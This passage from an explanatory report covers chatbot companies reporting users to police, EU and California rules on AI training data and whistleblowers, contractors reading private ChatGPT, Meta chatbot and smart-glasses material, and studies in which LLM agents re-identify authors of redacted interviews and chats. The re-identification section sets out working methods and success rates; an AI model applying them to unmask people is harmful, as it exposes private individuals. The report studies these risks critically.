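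O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the June account. In the letter, O'Leary dated this work only to the previous "several months", and Global News reported that OpenAI had not answered when asked exactly when the changes took effect.

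If OpenAI changed its criteria before 10 February, it already had a banned account on file that met the new standard, and reviewing old cases might have found it in time. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI would re-examine earlier flagged cases. The company did not specifically confirm this to the news site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). In the autumn, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that users' accounts could be paused after repeated cases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons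 Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

### Whether companies should report users

The best argument for reporting is that the chatbot company may be the only one to see a warning. A person in danger can't take precautions against a threat they don't know about. Police can check whether a user owns guns or has threatened anyone before, but a reviewer at OpenAI usually can't.

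Real attackers are rare, even among flagged users. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 flagged accounts, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers spot seven of the ten and wrongly report 1% of the others, or about 100 people, so fewer than 7% of their reports concern a real attacker. Under a looser rule, they spot nine but wrongly report 3%, or about 300 people. With the looser rule, reviewers find two more attackers, each of whom might have killed several people, but they also report about 200 more people to the police who would have hurt no one. Some of those 200 will be novelists, or people with frightening thoughts who were trying to get help. Other users may hear about the reports and stop confiding in anyone.

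OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests, which countries were involved or how the total compared with earlier quarters. People outside the company therefore cannot tell how often the referrals are right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those figures.

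One case that OpenAI cited shows how hard the judgement can be. A farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, where police arrested him. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer denies guilt and spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see what he was responding to, or whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

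The law on this is unsettled. Since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California has recognised that a psychotherapist may have a duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in its motion that it has no such duty. The company has a point, since a therapist has clinical training and knows the patient. But OpenAI has a written copy of the conversation and had staff whose job was to assess it. The company also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, though this is more relevant to how the chatbot behaved than to what the staff should have done. A hearing is due on 11 February 2027.

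Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favours openness over a push for more reports to the police, but the two are compatible. Reporting is easiest to defend when a user names a victim or describes a workable plan, and a trained person has read the whole conversation. It matters more that the company publishes its criteria and its mistakes as the threat gets vaguer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

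Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, and these rules expressly cover labelling and annotation. The provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must examine the data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. A provider that buys its labels from a vendor still has these duties.

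The article does not specify a number of raters, a minimum level of agreement or a demographic mix. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and would not normally cover an ordinary chatbot that helps the vet with an email. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document their training and testing, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

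Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is a different job from rating. The overseer works while the system is in use and must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. A recruiter who can reject the software's ranking of applicants may qualify as an overseer, but a rater who scored similar rankings during training can't intervene in anyone's application. A company therefore cannot meet Article 14 by showing that humans rated its model.

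Neither article binds companies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Protection for raters who speak up

A rater who has reported a danger to a supervisor without result may want to tell a regulator. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as a company's own staff. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The rater needs reasonable grounds to believe the report is true, but can go straight to the authorities. A confidentiality agreement cannot waive these rights.

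However, the directive covers only reports of certain breaches of law, and a harmful answer is not always a breach. While Article 10 is on hold, a rater has less to report under the AI Act. A rater in Nairobi would also find it hard to use European rules against a Kenyan employer.

California's protection is narrower. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful models. They can report violations of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A vendor's rater will usually fall outside this law, and bad advice about X-rays would fall far below the threshold.

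An older California law protects employees in general when they report a suspected breach of the law. It can help raters employed directly by a vendor, but generally not freelancers who do the same work. A developer could close much of this gap with contracts that require vendors to let every rater report directly to the developer's safety team and forbid them to punish anyone who does.

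## What raters have seen of users' private lives

Most of what outsiders know about what raters see comes from raters who talked to journalists, often anonymously because their contracts forbade them to talk. Their accounts call for some caution, since people remember the strangest conversations best and outsiders can rarely check what raters report. The best-documented cases also draw on leaked documents or many witnesses.

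Human review of private conversations is older than chatbots. In 2019, news outlets revealed that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, and that thousands of Amazon employees and contractors were transcribing clips from Alexa (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Microsoft's contractors often heard children, because Xbox consoles sometimes started listening by accident.

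### Project Lily

Project Lily, which has contractors score real ChatGPT conversations, became public on 14 September 2026. Cox, a reporter for the news site 404 Media, had seen the instruction guides, the rating system, workers' Slack channels and several real prompts. The project is separate from the review of flagged conversations, so a contractor can read a chat even if the user said nothing alarming.

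A rater picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. According to *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026), the rater then judges four answers, marking at least three passages in each, explaining what is good or bad about them, and scoring each answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly possible to improve). That makes at least 12 passages per task, so a conscientious rater can't skim. To decide whether a reply to the night vet is warm enough, the rater has to think about how upset she is.

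Raters see no username, but some tasks show them a summary of the user's stored memories. The summary covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and can include other personal background, such as where they may live. This could help a rater judge whether an answer suits the user. The summary also brings together things the user may have mentioned months apart, so someone rating a vet's email about her shifts might learn about an illness she asked about in the spring.

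In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written, so they clearly didn't expect a contractor to read it. Cox sensibly quotes none of the prompts, to protect the source, so readers cannot judge how sensitive they were.

The leaked material is strong evidence of how the task works and that real conversations reach contractors. The evidence about users' expectations is weaker. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their chats, which is an opinion, though the requests for secrecy support it. Cox writes in a follow-up article that the original report was based on internal documents and conversations with one such person. The three contractors interviewed for the follow-up worked on various OpenAI projects, so their accounts may not describe Lily.

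OpenAI confirmed to Cox that contractors read conversations after its Privacy Filter has processed them, and that the filter can miss sensitive details. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users about human review, and pointed to a help page only after the article came out. Constantin also reports that Google's Gemini does carry a notice that humans review some saved chats.

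One of the guides tells raters to escalate any task that contains personal information or a possible safety concern. OpenAI therefore expects its filter to miss things and relies on raters to catch some of them. Escalation may keep the next rater from seeing the personal information, but the first rater has already read it, and whoever handles the escalation may read it too.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. It reviews the chats of users who have switched on the relevant setting. It first removes their account identifiers, but this does not remove names written in the messages themselves. The leaked documents concern OpenAI's projects, so they are not evidence of what Anthropic's raters see.

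### Names and selfies in Meta's chatbot

In August 2025, four contractors who worked through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr told Business Insider what they had seen while reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbot. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) lists names, phone numbers, email addresses, gender and hobbies among the details they repeatedly saw. Users flirted with the chatbot, discussed people in their lives, and mentioned where they lived and what they did for work. Two contractors saw selfies from users in the US and India. Smith adds that some users sent explicit photos.

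Users typed some of these details themselves, though Meta's privacy policy warns against doing so. Meta supplied others by placing personal data beside the chat history. Users who leave their names out of every message can still be exposed this way, and a filter that cleans only the conversation doesn't remove the added data.

In a reply quoted by Smith, Meta said it had strict rules on access to personal data, intentionally limited what contractors saw, and told them how to handle any personal information they came across. It also said that contractors on projects about personalisation, which means tailoring answers to the user, may see certain personal information. Meta therefore defended some of the access that the contractors described. That defence has some merit, because a rater can't tell whether an answer suits a particular person without knowing something about that person, but it's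 hard to think of a rating task that requires the person's phone number.

Two of the contractors had also worked for other AI companies and said Meta's tasks were more likely to include personal information. Their comparison is useful because they had seen both sets of tasks, although the difference could come from the projects they happened to get.

One worker reported seeing personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week. The worker was estimating from memory, and "personal information" could mean anything from a hobby to a home address. The share also depends on which chats Meta sent to that worker, so it may not hold for ordinary conversations. Suppose the worker read 3,000 chats a week, of which 1,200 came from a personalisation project that attached personal data to every chat. If only a fifth of the other 1,800, the ordinary chats, contained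 personal details, the worker would still see them in 1,560 chats, or 52% of the total.

Meta promised to act against anyone who misused personal data. Its statement announced no change to what raters could see.

### Footage from Meta's glasses

Chatbot users choose what to type, but Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and microphone, so they can also record people who have never used a Meta product. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten revealed that footage from the glasses was reaching workers in Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses say they see users' most intimate moments*. The workers were employees of Sama, a vendor that labels data for AI companies.

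The newspapers spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. That is far more witnesses than in the other two cases, though some may not have handled the footage. The job was to label ordinary objects, such as plants and vehicles, to train Meta's AI to interpret its camera footage. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that several workers described clips of people having sex, changing clothes or leaving the bathroom naked. In *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, Gioino (2026) quotes one worker as saying, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies." Workers also saw credit card numbers and financial documents. In one case, glasses left on a bedside table filmed a partner who had never agreed to it.

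Some wearers may not have known they were recording. UploadVR's *Subcontractors see intimate Meta AI visual queries from smart glasses* explains that a question such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" makes the glasses take a picture. If the glasses wrongly detect "Hey Meta" in other speech, they may take a picture nobody asked for. Live AI, a feature available in the US and Canada, can also capture video. A wearer who started a recording and forgot about it could produce similar footage, and a rater would have trouble telling which had happened.

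Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, as its privacy policy states, and that it first filters the material to protect privacy. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* states that nobody anonymised the footage before review. Both accounts could be partly right if Meta ran a filter that often failed. A lawsuit over the glasses alleges roughly this, claiming that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's attempts at anonymisation. Blurring every face would still leave a bank card readable, and someone who knew the couple might recognise their bedroom.

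Reports also differ on how much choice wearers had. Gioino writes that the footage came from people who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder reports that users cannot turn the processing off. The two reports may be describing different settings, but under neither setting do other people in the footage have a choice. A small light on the glasses comes on when the camera is recording, but a person who notices it has no way to know that someone in Nairobi may watch the footage.

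Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, was more worried about these bystanders than about the wearers, because US privacy laws mostly help people manage their own data. Chatbots create a less visible version of the same problem. Martin Hale, the night vet's boss, never chose to use ChatGPT, yet a rater could read his full name and an accusation he has had no chance to answer.

The Next Web reports that Sama's workers had no way to flag footage they thought the camera had recorded without consent, and risked their jobs if they refused to label it. A worker in Nairobi who saw a stranger undressing was expected to label the scene and go on to the next clip. Project Lily's raters can at least escalate personal information.

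### The end of Sama's contract

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees in Nairobi six days' notice of redundancy, according to The Next Web. Not all of them had worked on the cancelled contract. Sama said in a statement, reported in TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*, that "a significant number" had, while TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most had. The cancelled work covered content and data annotation, so some of those laid off may never have seen a clip from the glasses.

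Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, but would not say which standards or when it had decided this. Sama said it was surprised and had received no warning of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing workers for speaking out and said the real standards were "standards of secrecy".

The timing fits Wambalo's explanation, but it could also fit Meta having lost confidence in Sama or wanting to distance itself from an embarrassing story. Complaints about Sama's work in internal messages from before 27 February would support Meta's account. Whatever the motive, more than a thousand people lost their jobs after colleagues described what was on their screens, and raters at other vendors will probably be less willing to talk as a result.

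The cancellation alone does not protect anyone's privacy, because Meta can send similar footage to another vendor. Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan human rights lawyer, told the BBC that the wider practice of outsourcing this work to East Africa was a "very flimsy foundation" for an entire industry.

### Regulators and courts

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to Meta in early March. It called the Swedish report "concerning" and asked how the company processes, stores and reviews footage from the glasses. Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation into whether the glasses comply with Kenyan law. Neither step establishes that Meta did anything illegal.

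In the US, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a proposed class action on behalf of buyers on 4 March against Meta and Luxottica of America, which makes the glasses. Their argument rests largely on Meta's advertising, which described the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". They allege that Meta was sending recordings to contractors in Kenya at the time. Hall thought Meta's liability was uncertain, partly because its terms of service already said that review of users' interactions with its AI could be "automated or manual". A court may therefore have to decide whether that sentence is enough to correct the impression the advertising gave.

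On 31 August, the plaintiffs expanded the case to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). They argue that even a bystander who agrees to appear in a recording has not agreed to let workers overseas inspect it. This argument about consent is strong, since people can hardly agree to something they have never heard of. It is less clear whether US law gives bystanders a claim, and Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* treats this as one of the main questions in the now-consolidated suit.

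MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports on later cases in which users allege that their glasses captured intimate footage of them and exposed it to paid reviewers abroad. In another case, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, a user alleges that his glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said the trigger words. If the device's records confirm this, they would support the idea that some of the footage was accidental. Meta told Hong that it would fight the allegations in the main case and that it takes steps to filter out identifying information. As of early September, nobody had proved those allegations in court.

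### How often raters see private details

OpenAI and Meta say they limit what raters learn about users, but in all three cases raters still saw personal details. Hiding the account name doesn't help when a memory summary mentions the user's town or a clip shows someone's face. Both companies acknowledged human review in general terms, but most of the detail about what raters saw came from workers or leaked documents.

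These reports give little evidence of how often raters see users' private lives. Meta sold more than seven million pairs of glasses in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many clips went to Sama or what share of them were intimate. Several workers may have been describing the same few shocking clips. Cox saw several of Project Lily's prompts, and nothing suggests they were a random sample.

The workers' accounts also mix private details, such as a message about a divorce, with identifying ones, such as a phone number. Either kind can appear without the other, so a useful count would record them separately. The risk is greatest when a conversation contains both.

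A rough calculation shows why the rate matters. If Project Lily had 500 contractors who each completed 20 tasks a day, five days a week, they would read 50,000 conversations a week, or one for every 18,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The vet's chance of having a message read in a given week would be tiny. Over 50 weeks, though, the contractors would read 2.5 million conversations. If the filter missed an identifying detail in 1% of them, 25,000 conversations would be affected, and at 10%, 250,000 would be.

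OpenAI could measure how often tasks still contain identifying details after filtering, rather than guess. Trained staff could check 1,000 filtered tasks drawn at random, which would give the rate to within about three percentage points. OpenAI could also count how often raters escalate a task because of personal information. That count would probably be too low, because a rater in a hurry may not bother, and one who would report a phone number might not realize that "the only night vet in Ellenby" also identifies someone.

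## How a conversation without a name can identify its author

Re-identification means linking a text that contains no direct identifiers to the person it came from. The usual method, linkage, is to take the indirect identifiers in the text, such as a job or a town, and look for a person who fits all of them.

### How ordinary details narrow the search

Suppose a woman in a region of 500,000 people asks a chatbot to help with a presentation. Along the way she mentions that she lives in Wexcombe, works as a nurse, has psoriasis, and is helping test a new system for recording drugs on her ward. The town and the numbers are invented.

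| Detail | Share of people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the region | | 500,000 |
| Lives in Wexcombe | 1 in 10 | 50,000 |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| Has psoriasis | 1 in 50 | 10 |
| Is testing the drug-record system | 1 in 10 nurses | 1 |

Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the details are independent, so that nurses are as likely as anyone else to live in Wexcombe or to have psoriasis, but real details are often related. If Wexcombe has the region's main hospital, nurses might make up three in 100 of its residents, and the search would end with three people. To avoid the assumption, a searcher would need to know the share of nurses among Wexcombe's residents, then the share of those nurses with psoriasis, and so on, and nobody has these figures for most combinations.

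The final "1" is also only an average. We already know that the woman who wrote the message fits, but others may fit too. If each other person in the region has a one in 500,000 chance of fitting, there will be one other match on average, and only about a 37% chance of none. A fifth detail, shared by one person in 20, would raise the chance that she is the only match to about 95%. The night vet wrote that she was the only one in Ellenby, so a searcher would not need this calculation.

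A few details can be enough to identify someone in real populations too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's well-known estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of people in the US.

However, a detail helps only if the searcher can find it somewhere else. The hospital's website might list the staff testing the drug system, but not which of them have psoriasis. A stranger who can't use the psoriasis to narrow the search is left with about 50 nurses, while a colleague who has noticed her skin may identify her on the first guess. If the stranger finds her by other means, they also learn that she has psoriasis.

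### Who might make the connection

A rater may recognise the author of a conversation as someone they know. A BMJ blog post on sharing clinical trial data calls this "inadvertent re-identification" and counts it as a privacy breach even though it is accidental. Banning raters from looking users up does not prevent it, because people can't choose not to recognise a friend.

On a service with users all over the world, raters should rarely get a conversation from someone they know. If a rater knows 500 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and gets conversations at random, the chance that a given conversation comes from an acquaintance is about one in 1.8 million. If raters read 2.5 million conversations a year, it would happen once or twice, and the rater might not notice. But vendors need raters who understand the language, and for a language with three million users, the chance would be one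 in 6,000. An acquaintance is also more likely to do something with what they learn, particularly if they know the user's boss.

A rater can also deliberately try to identify the author. Typing "night vet Ellenby" into a search engine takes a few seconds, and a rater who does it on their own phone leaves no trace on the vendor's systems. If the practice lists its staff online, the rater now knows the name of a woman who is pregnant and in dispute with her employer. Raters risk their jobs by doing this and usually have little time, so few are likely to try it often. They also see only the conversations the vendor gives them.

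Someone who obtains a leaked file of thousands of conversations can automate the search, ignore the difficult cases and keep trying for months. They can also start with a person they know, such as a former partner, and look for a conversation that fits. This is often easier because they already know private facts that aren't on any website. A confidentiality agreement with the vendor's staff gives no protection once the file has left the company.

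### What people tell chatbots

Researchers have counted personal details in two large collections of chats and got very different results. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used only one conversation from each internet address so that heavy users would not dominate the sample.

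Software found personal details in more than 70% of the conversations, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove them. Many were names in stories, and the software could not tell fictional characters from real people, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to how often people reveal something about a real person. Two other results are more informative. The software found personal details in 48% of translation requests, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and documents. Almost 15% of conversations touched on a sensitive subject that such software does not look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

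These figures are old and come from an unusual group. WildChat did not require an account, which the researchers warn may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing.

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) studied 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had made public through share links. A language model searched them for private information, ignoring public figures and well-known places, and found at least one disclosure in 8.1% of them. The rate was 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. The overall rate is close to ChatGPT's because 87% of the conversations came from ChatGPT.

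The researchers rated about three-quarters of the disclosures as low risk, typically a single indirect identifier. They rated 20.6% as high risk and 2.6% as critical, a level that includes passwords and the health details of identifiable people.

Three experts reviewed 200 of the conversations to check the model. They found that 83% of its detections were right (its precision) and that it detected 69% of the real cases (its recall). It wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 conversations that the experts considered harmless. That rate is higher than the 8.1% it flagged in the whole collection, so the test cases must have been harder than usual, and their error rates can't be used to correct the 8.1%. The model also over-reported location, the most common category, finding 24 cases in the test while the experts found about 12 on average.

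Mollaeefar and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because people chose to share these chats and probably kept more private ones to themselves. That is reasonable, but the false alarms may have inflated the rate.

Users revealed more in long conversations. Among roughly 2,000 conversations long enough for the researchers to split into parts, 20% contained a disclosure, and 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. The researchers suggest people become less careful as they go on. Some may also add real names and addresses only when a letter is ready to send, much as the vet asked for her phone number at the end of the email.

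### Several conversations from one person

The nurse might mention Wexcombe, her psoriasis and the drug system in three separate chats. But some raters see summaries of users' stored memories, and a summary of hers could show one rater all three details.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to research. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without any detectable request from the user. GPT-4o classified 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the categories that EU law protects most strictly, such as health. About 35% of the users had health information in their memories, although OpenAI says ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. These shares are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only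 74% of the time on average.

A company can also make conversations easier to combine by replacing each user's name with a code, a form of pseudonymisation. This helps it find repeated faults, but if the same code appears on all the nurse's chats, anyone with the file can read them together.

AOL showed the danger in 2006, when it published users' search histories with numbers in place of their names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 40 of these histories to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and carry out several steps on its own. They excluded people who had searched for their own names and chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. In ten cases, the agent proposed a specific person and the researchers could confirm the match from public evidence. Because the sample was so selective, this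 result does not show how many AOL users an agent could identify.

Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of having more text. They split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and used language models to match them. When set so that 90% of its matches were right, the system matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

### Tests on interviews and online accounts

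In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work, with some identifying details redacted. The next month, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether the 125 scientists interviewed could be identified. A model first picked out the 24 who seemed to discuss published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that matched each scientist's description, and Li checked the highest-confidence matches by hand.

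Li linked six of the 24 interviews to specific works. When the work was a thesis, the match identified the scientist, because a thesis has only one author. When it was a paper with several authors, the match left a short list of candidates. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some interviewees had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules, so a match could do them real harm.

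Li suggested that Anthropic withdraw the interviews and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The point about consent is fair, but people can easily fail to realise that an account of their research identifies them. The interviewer had also assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

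In February, Lermen and colleagues tried a similar search on 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct. They judged the other two wrong because parts of those transcripts contradicted the person's academic profile. They had no list of the real participants, so the nine are not certain.

To check the agent's answers against known identities, the researchers tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to find the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

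They also built a system that extracts details from two sets of profiles, finds the most similar pairs and checks the best candidates. At best it achieved 68% recall with 90% precision. For 1,000 people, that would mean 680 correct matches and about 76 wrong ones. Adding more candidates reduced recall only moderately. When the system had to find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account, its recall at 90% precision was 68% among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. An older statistical method achieved 0.1%.

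Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts may care little about anonymity, which probably makes them easier to find. Everyone in the LinkedIn test also had a matching account among the candidates, which a real searcher could not count on. More of the matches would be wrong if many people had no account to find.

In October, *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) got around the problem of unknown identities by using artificial interviews. Wen and Li started with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit's "I am a…" forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model then wrote an interview for each person, using facts from those pages but hinting at employers and publications instead of naming them. Reviewers removed any remaining direct identifiers. Given a mix of 50 of these interviews and 50 real ones, readers did no better than chance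 at telling them apart.

The researchers gave the interviews to 15 AI set-ups, and the best five correctly named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. The hard part was finding the right person through search, since even the best search turned up the right name for only 53% of interviews. When the right person did appear in the results, the systems named them correctly 91% of the time. Three models could also name 15% to 28% of the people without searching, apparently because they had learned about them in training. Blocking web access would therefore not fully protect anyone who is well known online.

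Many of the systems' guesses were wrong, which puts people who never used the chatbot at risk. A searcher could attribute the vet's complaint to a vet in the next town. But the systems' confidence ratings were often a good guide to which guesses were right. For six of the systems, keeping only the guesses marked highly confident raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Someone with a leaked file could use these ratings to discard most of the wrong names.

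Wen and Li then used standard software to mask names, places and similar details in 143 interviews that at least one of 12 set-ups had previously identified. After masking, at least one set-up still identified 122 of them (85.3%), and Kimi K3 alone identified all 122. The masking had changed only 0.42% of the characters and left most descriptions of people's work intact. The sample excluded interviews that no set-up had identified before masking, so the 85.3% figure does not apply to masked interviews in general. More extensive editing worked better, but some systems still succeeded.

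### How far the results apply to ordinary chats

Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted most matches only after the same person came up in at least three of four searches. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a system can make the same mistake three times, so some of the 43 may be wrong. The main search used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and a stronger one might have found more people.

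The gap between 3.4% and 47% probably has a lot to do with who the people were. Everyone in the artificial test had a public web page, and the model wrote their interviews from those pages, so the text was bound to contain searchable facts. Most people in the real interviews probably had less about themselves online. Profession also mattered within the artificial test. Averaged across the 15 set-ups, confident guesses correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer and publications are easy to look up and point to one person, while dozens of actors may share a film credit.

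The match rate also depends on which interviews are counted. Li's six matches are 25% of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, but 4.8% of all 125 scientists. The 25% figure is a reasonable guide to the risk for someone who describes a publication to a chatbot, while 4.8% is closer to the risk for the whole group.

Even a 3.4% rate would be serious in a large leak, since it would mean 3,400 people identified for every 100,000 conversations. But that rate may not hold for chats. The interviewer asked people to describe their work, whereas many chatbot users only want a recipe or help with spelling. On the other hand, chats can contain things people wouldn't tell an interviewer, and one user may have hundreds of chats.

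No published test has tried to name a large, representative group of ordinary chatbot users from their conversations. In the closest test, which was very small, Ko and colleagues selected 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions that their own group had recorded, and masked the names, email addresses and file paths. By combining clues from several sessions, the agent correctly named one person in a group of no more than 12 possible users. Most of the conversations only narrowed the search to a broad set of people. The test shows that users can be identified from real chats, but it provides almost no evidence of how often this happens. Researchers could measure that by asking volunteers to donate their chats, as Dash and colleagues did, filtering the chats as a developer does before review, and counting how many volunteers an agent could name.

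In a larger experiment, described in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could match an anonymous conversation, without looking for names, to a user whose earlier chats it already held. Their software converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and searched for the most similar earlier one. They set it to wrongly match no more than 10% of the users who had no earlier chats on file.

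At that setting, the software correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known WildChat users, and for 50% to 75% of about 30 people who used AI to write code. Programmers often return to the same project, which probably makes their chats easier to match. For WildChat, a 10% success rate with a 10% false-match rate would produce about as many wrong matches as right ones if only half of the anonymous users had earlier chats on file. Still, random guessing would have found at most 1% of the known users. Rewriting the conversations to remove identifying details and distinctive style made little difference.

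WildChat identifies its users by internet address and browser settings, so these matches did not reveal anyone's name. But a chatbot company often has the account holder's name. If the vet deletes her conversation and OpenAI keeps a de-identified copy, someone with access to her other chats might be able to work out that it was hers.

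## How personal details are removed before review

The best-documented tool for removing personal details is Privacy Filter, the model that OpenAI runs on ChatGPT conversations before review. In April 2026, OpenAI released a version that anyone can download and run on a laptop. An earlier version masked personal information in training data, according to OpenAI (2025).

OpenAI says in its announcement that it uses a fine-tuned version, which it has trained further for its own purposes. The published scores are for the public version, so they do not measure the filter that OpenAI runs on ChatGPT conversations. The internal version may well work better on chats, but outsiders can't check this.

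### What Privacy Filter masks

The model card, a technical description that OpenAI (2026) published with the filter, lists eight categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Private person | A private individual's name, or a username that identifies them |
| Private address | A specific location or address linked to a private person |
| Private email | A personal email address |
| Private phone | A private person's phone number |
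| Private URL | A web or internet address that identifies a private person or is meant for a private audience |
| Private date | A date of birth, or another date that identifies a private person |
| Account number | A credit card, bank account or other account number |
| Secret | A password or other credential |

In the night vet's message, the filter may mask "Ellenby" as well as Hale's name and the phone number, because OpenAI counts towns as addresses in its main test. But no category covers jobs or pregnancy, so those details would stay. OpenAI deliberately trained the filter to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person, and a developer who wants a different policy has to retrain it.

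The filter also has to separate private details from public ones, and the distinction is unclear. In a business email shown in the announcement, the filter masked a product's launch date, although the date hardly identifies anyone.

### From labels to masked text

Privacy Filter gives every token one of 33 labels. One is for ordinary text, and the other 32 pair each of the eight categories with one of four positions: the token begins a detail, continues it, ends it, or is the whole detail. In "Martin Hale", the first word should get the label for beginning a private person's name, and the second should get the label for ending one.

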